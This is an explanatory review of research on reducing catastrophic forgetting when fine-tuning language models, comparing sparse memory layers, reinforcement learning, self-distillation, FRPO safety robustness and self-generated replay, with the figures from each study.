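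In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with each training batch containing paraphrases of a single fact. Sparse memory fine-tuning updated 500 slots per step. The team tested old knowledge with NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions on other subjects. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. These falls were from a low level, however, since the ordinary model's F1 score was only about 0.14 when training had barely changed it.

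This comparison used plain gradient descent for the memory layer and Adam for the other methods, because those optimisers worked best for each. The choice of optimiser does not explain the difference in forgetting. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning scored 0.65 on the new facts but 0.01 on NaturalQuestions, and LoRA scored 0.58 and 0.09. Sparse memory fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts, and it still forgot less than the other methods when all of them used Adam.

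The choice of slots mattered most when only a few were updated. Ranking slots only by how often the batch used them led to more forgetting, and with 50 slots it also led to less learning. Each fact seems to occupy only a small part of the memory. Lin and colleagues found that the paraphrases of a fact and the matching question typically shared 100 to 500 slots, and for some facts updating 25 was enough. The method also caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning and LoRA when the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

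Both experiments involved looking up facts, which a developer could also store in a searchable database outside the model. Lin and colleagues hope the method will extend to reasoning and programming, where retrieval is harder, but they have not tested this. The method also requires a model built with a memory layer, which most public models don't have.

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to remove this obstacle by replacing three feed-forward layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new memory on general conversations to repair it. They then taught the model facts from 1,000 trivia questions, which it learned within a few hundred steps with little forgetting. Full fine-tuning raised the loss on school mathematics but learned few of the facts in that time, so the comparison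 does not show how much each method forgets for the same amount of learning.

They also tried choosing slots by the score $p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is a slot's share of the current uses and $q_i$ is its estimated share in general text. This score is the slot's contribution to the KL divergence between the two distributions. It led to slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF on the trivia questions but made training more stable on a second set of factual questions.

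## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks

LoRA, Subspace Tuning and ADEPT limit what training can do to a model's weights. Reinforcement learning sets no such limit, yet it often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning to copy ones the developer provides. The developer provides a way to score these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the difference in forgetting and looked for its cause.

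They used a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question $x$, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the language experiments, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. If 16 of the 64 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The losses for the two kinds of training are

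$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{dataset}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad L_{\mathrm{RL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of answers the model already gives.

### New skills and retained abilities

In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and kept those with the correct final answer. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model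 to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

The team trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with substantial losses on the old ones. On chemistry and tool use, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning kept some of its old ability at moderate accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general ability but faced the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

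### KL divergence as a predictor

Repeating reinforcement learning on a language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the team used a small network to look for a predictor of forgetting. The network had already learned to recognise clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so 0 and 8 were both correct for an image of a 4. The team then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

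The best predictor was KL divergence on the new task, with the original model $\pi_0$ put first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Measure of change | Share explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL of old outputs from new | 0.96 |
| KL of new outputs from old | 0.93 |
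| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, unweighted | 0.34 |

Importance-weighted changes to the parameters, which EWC penalises, predicted forgetting much less well than changes in the outputs did. Some parameters changed a lot without causing forgetting, while some small changes did cause it.

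For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. The team attributes the rest to measurement noise, but other causes could contribute.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by calculating which correct labels would move the small network's outputs least, then using them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. They have no explanation for why a larger change in outputs on the new task damages unrelated abilities.

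### How a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 to two correct answers and 0.75 to a wrong one. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in proportion, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.20}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}=\ln 4\approx 1.39\ \text{nats}.$$

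A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If a dataset contains only the rarer correct answer, copying it perfectly gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.00$ nats. Copying only the more common one gives 1.61 nats. All three new distributions give only correct answers, but reweighting both answers changes the model least. *RL's Razor* proves that this holds in general. It also proves that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the nearest perfect solution under certain conditions, which neural networks don't strictly meet.

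The proof and this example use the divergence of the new distribution from the old, whereas the best predictor is the divergence of the old from the new. In that direction all three divergences would be infinite, because the original model gives 0.75 to an answer that the new one never gives. Real models do not assign a probability of exactly zero. If the reweighted model leaves 1% on the wrong answer, and the model that copies the rarer answer leaves 1% on each of the other two, the divergences are 2.89 and 3.69 nats. The reweighted model still has the smaller divergence here, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

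Another difference from supervised fine-tuning is that reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. The team compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of the two differences.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it trains | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed outside source | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

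1–0 Reinforce retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning therefore came from on-policy training and did not need negative examples.

### Several modes in one model

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured the average drop across the other tasks, a mathematics test, and two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the training answers for supervised fine-tuning. REINFORCE is a simpler on-policy method than GRPO. Each cell gives the gain on the new task followed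 by the drop elsewhere, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
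| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models learned instruction-following better with supervised fine-tuning than with either on-policy method, but supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting in every comparison. Llama's win rate on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task.

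These results are surprising from one point of view. Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal model that has the new skill and all the old ones. In theory, supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, known as forward KL, which penalises the model for missing anything the ideal model would do. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, or reverse KL, which penalises it for doing things the ideal model would not. A model can therefore achieve a fairly low reverse KL by concentrating on one of the ideal model's behaviours and neglecting the rest. This suggests that reinforcement learning should abandon old skills more readily. (These divergences measure the distance to an ideal model, while *RL's Razor* measures the distance from the original one.)

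Chen and colleagues examined the puzzle in a simulation where one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the model was also a single bell curve, reverse KL caused more forgetting than forward KL, as expected. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new curve, the model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

The order reversed when the model had two peaks, or modes, one on the old knowledge and the other some distance from the new task. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first almost intact. Forward KL stretched the second peak and then took probability from the first, reducing overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. When the new task was further from the second peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak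 model because they already have many distinct behaviours.

Their results only partly support KL divergence as a predictor. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in each comparison, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across all methods, tasks and the two smaller models they measured. This is a harsh test because it combines tasks, with divergences ranging from below 1 to over 1,000. But even within one task, a method with a larger divergence could forget less. When the smallest Qwen trained on general knowledge, copying the larger Llama gave a divergence of 9.2 and a drop of 11.9 points, while copying its own original correct answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points.

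This last method, called Self-SFT, is a problem for the KL account. The original model's correct answers follow exactly the nearest correct distribution in the worked example, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. This is possibly because the dataset held at most five answers to each question and the model trained on them twice, which could change it much more than a simple reweighting would. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the forgetting in the two Qwen models tested, leaving it mild or absent. A developer may get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

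### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which a hospital may not have for something like a referral letter, although it may have many good letters. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a way to learn on-policy from such examples. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model acts as both student and teacher:

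1. The student receives the request alone and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the request and an expert's example answer, with an instruction to respond in its own words.
3. The teacher does not write anything. At each position in the student's answer, it gives the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
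5. The teacher's weights become a moving average of the student's, and the process repeats with another request.

For a request $x$ and an example $c$, the loss is

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big).$$

The team derived the method with this reverse KL, but forward KL at each token worked better in practice. After training, the model works without the example.

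The teacher has to be accurate without differing too much from the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when given the example. With the example, its outputs diverged from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

The team tested SDFT on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. Models trained with SDFT learned each skill better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they lost little performance on the six general benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*. When one model learned all three skills in turn, its earlier skills remained stable with SDFT but declined with supervised fine-tuning as soon as training on the next task began. Distilling from the original model to repair a fine-tuned one recovered only part of the lost ability.

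SDFT could also teach facts. The team wrote questions about natural disasters in 2025 that were not covered in the model's pretraining data. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on the same material and 9% after continued pretraining on articles about the disasters. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the model scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

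SDFT was particularly useful for a model that writes out its reasoning when the training examples contained only final answers. Supervised fine-tuning on medical questions lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses only to about 4,200 tokens.

The method depends on how well a model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it scored below supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but four points above it with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points above it with a 14-billion-parameter model. It worked poorly for teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model didn't already do so. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student model also sometimes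 learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss prevented this.

### Limiting the teacher's influence

SDFT always moves the student towards the teacher's full distribution, however much the two differ. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, set a limit at each token. Let $P$ be the student's distribution and $T$ the teacher's. The program looks for the target $Q$ that stays closest to the student while containing at least a chosen amount $\gamma$ of the teacher's information:

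$$\min_Q \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{P(v)}\ge\gamma.$$

When the limit affects the result, the solution is a weighted blend:

$$Q(v)\propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}.$$

The program finds $\lambda$ for each token by trial and error, raising it if $Q$ contains too little information and lowering it if $Q$ contains too much. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. By the formula above, the teacher's distribution contains 0.83 nats of information. If $\gamma$ is half of that, $\lambda$ is about 0.72 and the target is 0.35 and 0.65, whereas SDFT would have used the teacher's 0.2 and 0.8.

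Many small changes can still add up to a large one, because the student is a moving reference point. iSDFT therefore also compares it with a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\ell=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,P).$$

A larger $\mu$ keeps the student closer to its original behaviour. The second term is the divergence that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*, but here it is measured at each token of the student's answer.

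Khamis and colleagues tested iSDFT on four language models and two specialised tasks. It learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, and equally well in the other. On the original SDFT tests of general ability, 73% of iSDFT's scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the strongest alternative. iSDFT also had the largest average improvement on each of ten further benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

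### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation in a more ambitious design, in which the model alternates between receiving new information and reorganising what it has learned. The model has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, with fast blocks taking in recent information and slower ones keeping knowledge for longer. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the idea to a wider audience in October 2026.

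The sleep phase has two stages. In the first, called memory consolidation, the program activates unused parameters in a slower block and transfers knowledge into them from a faster one. The model without the new parameters is the teacher, and the enlarged model is the student. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's outputs. It also tries to continue partly hidden text the teacher wrote, and gets a reward for coming close to the original. The program then switches off some parameters in the faster block. Older parameters in the slower block stay stable while the new ones provide room to learn.

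In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training data and uses reinforcement learning to practise recent knowledge and improve existing skills. To encourage the model to connect different subjects, the program sometimes combines parts of the network, called experts, that would not normally work together on the same input.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on learning facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning. They report that the results support both sleep and the gradual addition of parameters. Because the method combines extra capacity, distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, its overall success is weak evidence that any one of them helps. It also requires much more from a developer than SDFT, which works with an ordinary chat model.

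### Learning rate as a rival explanation

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in their losses, their feedback, often their learning rates, and the source of the answers they train on. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried to isolate this last difference. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers from the same families, using text generated by either the student or the teacher. They varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately, and measured forgetting on seven benchmarks.

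In the main Llama experiments, average scores on the old benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$. At $5\times10^{-5}$, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whoever wrote the training text. In a finer comparison on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training at nearly every learning rate. The best accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

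The direction of KL had more effect on learning. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% in every setting, but with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL worked better on the student's own text. For forward KL, the gradient for a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it lies between −1 and 1. The reverse KL gradient contains the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities and can become much larger when the student gives a high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher.

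These results seriously weaken the claim that on-policy text prevents forgetting by itself, but they do not show that lowering the learning rate would make supervised fine-tuning match reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* compared the best results across a range of rates for each method. In *Retaining by Doing*, a lower rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy even after more training. The distillation students could learn well at a low rate, perhaps because their feedback was richer. It included the teacher's probability for every possible token, not just the one token in a written answer.

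On-policy text still consistently helped students solve harder versions of Countdown, although this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. With reverse KL, it also made students less likely to imitate the teacher's style. A developer distilling from a stronger model should therefore try forward KL with a low learning rate before using extra compute to generate new text throughout training.

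### The effect of later training

A model may also need to keep a skill it learned through reinforcement learning when someone later fine-tunes it for something else. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems, one with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning. They then gave both the same ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on other data. The table shows how much of its mathematics accuracy each copy kept, averaged over three tests.

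| Later training data | Mathematics learned with GRPO | Mathematics learned with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect mathematics solutions | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Incorrect program code | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Summaries of news articles | 95.0% | 72.6% |

Reinforcement learning had no advantage when the later training was on mathematics, but a large one when it was on summaries. However, the mathematics data contained only wrong solutions, so that result shows the effect of bad training in the same subject and may not apply to ordinary training data. The gap after summarisation also depends heavily on two competition tests of only 30 problems each. On the third test, which had 500 problems, the copy trained by supervised fine-tuning kept 97% of its accuracy and the GRPO copy kept over 99%.

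To explain these results, Jiang and colleagues compared how GRPO and supervised fine-tuning had changed the weights. The two methods' changes were in almost unrelated directions, and GRPO's were more concentrated. Keeping only the eight strongest directions of change in each matrix preserved 83% of GRPO's improvement in mathematics but 27% of supervised fine-tuning's. Removing just the strongest direction left 81% of GRPO's improvement and 95% of supervised fine-tuning's. A skill that depends on a few directions may survive later training that doesn't change them but degrade under training that does. This fits the pattern in the table, though the team did not show directly that later training changed these directions.

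Another copy, trained by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the GRPO model, kept much of the same advantage. The source of the answers again seems to matter, although this copy became less stable after training on wrong mathematical solutions and often wrote overly long responses. With a strong EWC penalty, the two original copies kept 75% and 77% of their accuracy after training on the wrong solutions, instead of about 50%.

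### Safety behaviour under fine-tuning

Refusing dangerous requests is another skill that later training can damage, even when the new data are harmless. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this in Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and in Mistral. They trained the models for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics at a range of learning rates, with and without LoRA. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model rose, and helpfulness had nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token. The scores fell less in larger models.

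Their remedy, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), changes the safety training itself to prepare the model for later fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the model's average reward $r$. FRPO instead maximises the lowest average reward of any model $Q$ within a KL distance $\rho$ of the current model $\pi$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)].$$

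The program does not have to search through these nearby models. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem reduces to maximising

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big],$$

along with the usual penalty for moving away from the model before safety training. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9. But with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the first scores 0.8 and the second only about 0.45, because a small shift in its behaviour could make the bad answer much more common.

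After fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than those trained with GRPO. Their safety still declined, particularly in Mistral, but more slowly. This was not because they learned less from fine-tuning, as Mistral then scored 56.2% on school mathematics with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. When later training changed the models very little, GRPO models scored higher on safety because GRPO had maximised their average reward before that training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for stability under small changes to the weights, also helped, but less than FRPO.

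Sabbaghi and colleagues then applied FRPO to mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either GRPO or FRPO to about 73% accuracy on a set of 500 problems, then fine-tuned it on program code with LoRA. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version but only to 64.5% for the FRPO version at its best setting, $\lambda = 2$. Both versions scored about 62% on programming. With FRPO at other values of $\lambda$, mathematics accuracy fell further, to 53.6% at 0.5 and 44.5% at 10. The team gives a rule for estimating a good value of $\lambda$ from the spread of rewards and the expected KL distance.

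FRPO needs no extra computation, but a developer has to use it while teaching the behaviour that later training might damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded chat model can choose a low learning rate and monitor the KL divergence, but it can't apply FRPO to the safety training the model has already had.

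## Released chat models adapted without their original training data

In *Made in Hungary*, Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (September 2026) examined three chat models that Hungarian teams had adapted to Hungarian. The teams had not measured forgetting, so Osváth and colleagues compared each model with the one it was built from.

### Hungarian gains and general losses

The first model, Racka-4B, is based on Qwen3-4B, a chat model that writes out its reasoning. In *Racka*, Csibi, Gortka and colleagues (2026) replaced 32,000 rare tokens, mostly from non-Latin scripts, with Hungarian ones, which reduced the average Hungarian word from 3.1 tokens to 1.7. They then trained the model with rank-64 LoRA on 160 billion tokens of plain text, only 44% of it Hungarian. The rest was English (24%), German (21%) and code (11%), which stood in for Qwen's unpublished training data. They expected LoRA and the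 mixture of text to limit forgetting, and left instruction tuning for later work.

Another team built ChatPULI from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and PULI Trio-Q Chat from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team continued pretraining each model on Hungarian and multilingual text, then fine-tuned it on instructions and conversations. The table gives each original model's scores on Hungarian tests before and after training on plain text. For the two PULI models, it also gives scores after instruction tuning.

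| Hungarian test | Qwen3-4B → Racka | Llama 3.1 8B → plain text → ChatPULI | Qwen2.5 7B → plain text → PULI Trio-Q Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 85.6 → 98.4 | 93.2 → 93.7 → 99.3 | 43.7 → 85.4 → 97.1 |
| Knowledge | 70.7 → 34.1 | 34.2 → 19.8 → 43.5 | 48.5 → 4.7 → 59.6 |
| Following the prompt | 74.0 → 32.0 | 55.8 → 38.2 → 64.0 | 56.2 → 2.6 → 69.4 |
| Relevance of answers | 66.0 → 28.6 | 65.4 → 44.0 → 80.0 | 27.2 → 1.2 → 76.0 |
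| Summarising | 84.9 → 21.6 | 75.9 → 56.7 → 63.3 | 64.9 → 0.0 → 40.4 |

All three models improved at Hungarian grammar. Training on plain text alone left the Qwen2.5 model almost unable to work as an assistant, but after instruction tuning it scored higher than the original on every test in the table except summarising. ChatPULI changed in the same way, but by less. The team did not try instruction tuning without the plain text, so neither result shows that the plain text was necessary.

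Racka had no instruction tuning and remained far below Qwen3-4B on everything except grammar. Csibi and colleagues had reported almost identical averages for the two models on translated benchmarks (45.4 and 45.3), but most of those tests compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, so neither model could reason before answering. When Osváth and colleagues let both models reason, Qwen3-4B led by 15.8 points on average.

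They also ran general benchmarks, mostly in English. C-Eval contains Chinese exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions with four options.

| General test | Qwen3-4B → Racka | Llama 3.1 8B → ChatPULI | Qwen2.5 7B → PULI Trio-Q Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 82.9 → 59.7 | 68.5 → 65.2 | 75.5 → 73.4 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 77.5 → 58.1 | 52.7 → 46.3 | 79.2 → 75.9 |
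| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 51.4 → 28.3 | 28.8 → 28.1 | 34.5 → 28.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.3 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 46.4 | 88.6 → 82.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.3 → 56.7 | 73.9 → 48.4 | 71.4 → 53.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 92.0 → 29.9 | 57.8 → 12.0 | 71.2 → 37.7 |

The PULI models kept most of their general knowledge but lost 18 to 26 points on following instructions and even more on programming. Their instruction tuning restored chat behaviour in Hungarian but not these abilities. Racka lost 62 points on programming, although its training text included about 18 billion tokens of code. Osváth and colleagues could not tell how much of Racka's loss came from LoRA's limits, the choice of text or the lack of instruction tuning.

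### Why plain text damages a chat model

The loss on plain text measures only how well the model predicts the next token of a document. Training to reduce this loss improves spelling and grammar directly. A chat model learns its other behaviors, such as following a request for three bullet points or refusing a dangerous request, in later training on conversations. Predicting documents rarely requires these behaviors, so the loss does not rise when they weaken.

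Behavior learned through reinforcement learning may be especially easy to damage. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, cites research in which reinforcement learning changed only small parts of a network. Long training on new text could easily disturb those parts.

The original training data needed for replay are rarely public, and substitutes such as Racka's English and code data contain documents rather than the conversations that taught the model to be an assistant. Reinforcement learning also leaves no fixed set of correct answers to replay. For multilingual models, even a good substitute could be expensive, because it would have to cover every language the model supports (more than 140 for Gemma 3). The downloaded model still contains the assistant behaviour, though, and most alternatives to replaying the original data use the model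 to preserve it.

### Replay written by the model

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) had the original model generate its own replay data. They collected 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Before any fine-tuning, the model answered each prompt once in its normal chat format, using at most 512 tokens. They saved the answers without checking them for correctness, because the aim was to record how the model behaves.

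Fine-tuning then used 32 questions about new facts and 32 saved answers in every step. For the new facts, the program used the ordinary loss, $L_{\mathrm{facts}}$. For a saved answer $z$ to a prompt $r$, it compared the model being trained, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$, at every token:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{facts}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid r,z_{<t})\big)\right].$$

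The second term applies only to the contexts in the saved answers. It can protect other contexts only indirectly, through the shared weights, so the choice of prompts determines which behaviour the method protects.

Shi and colleagues trained three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on facts from energy and engineering documents and, separately, on facts from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Standard fine-tuning on answers of about 30 tokens shortened the models' median reply to IFEval prompts from 190 words to 20. When asked to write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

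Scores fell by 28 to 45 points on the four benchmarks that required a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, where the scoring program compared the probabilities of the answer options. On a set of reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%. Much of the damage was therefore to how the models answered, as in the cases of spurious forgetting.

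The next table averages results over the three models and two subjects. The first column of figures is the rise in the percentage of new questions answered correctly, where an answer counts as correct if at least two of three judge models rate it correct. The second is the average drop across the five benchmarks, with any gain counted as zero. The first seven rows are existing methods, and the next three are variants of InstructReplay that each change one component.

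| Training | New facts learned | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| DFT (loss weighted by each token's current probability) | 2.9 | 30.6 |
| KL penalty on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| SDFT | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| RAFT (refined answers plus distillation) | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| New answers rewritten by the original model | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| Replay of text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
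| Replay of answers supplied with the prompts | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Replay of the model's answers, ordinary loss | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 |

InstructReplay taught the models as many facts as standard fine-tuning did and prevented more than 90% of the loss in general ability. The replay text mattered far more than the loss function. With the same prompts and loss function, replaying the answers supplied with the prompt collection caused 7.5 points of forgetting, compared with 3.1 for the model's own answers. The supplied answers had a different style, which the model then learned. A KL penalty on the new answers hardly helped, partly because it covered only about a tenth as many tokens.

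The ordinary loss worked nearly as well as KL because a token sampled from the original model gives the same gradient as KL on average, with more noise. A developer who uses the ordinary loss can delete the original model once it has generated its answers.

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between learning and forgetting. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the engineering documents, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.25 cut the loss of general ability from 20.3 points to 1.4. Raising it to 4 preserved slightly more general ability but lost a quarter of the new facts. All the main results use 0.25.

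The advantage over the best rival was clear in biomedicine but not in engineering, where the uncertainty range included zero for all three models. Training lasted only 300 steps, and the benchmarks tested the same kinds of skill as the replay prompts. Shi and colleagues did not check whether the models still refused harmful requests. A hospital using this method would have to add such requests to the replay prompts and run its own tests.

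### Unprompted replay and spare capacity

The replay of unprompted text in the table is based on a method from *Forgetting in Language Models*, released in May 2026. The model receives only the marker that begins a document and generates text from there. Even after instruction tuning, Llama 3.2 1B responded to this marker with text that resembled its pretraining data, including the opening of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

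The team fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty on the model's own samples almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public text from another model's training data. But replaying that public text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model then had to learn a new corpus as well as Verilog.

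These results look better than the 9.2-point loss with unprompted replay in the InstructReplay experiments, but the tests differed. Shi and colleagues found that unprompted replay left MMLU scores almost unchanged but lowered IFEval scores by 14 points. Text outside the chat format seems to protect knowledge better than it protects assistant behaviour. Shi and colleagues also used their own training settings, so they did not reproduce the earlier method exactly.

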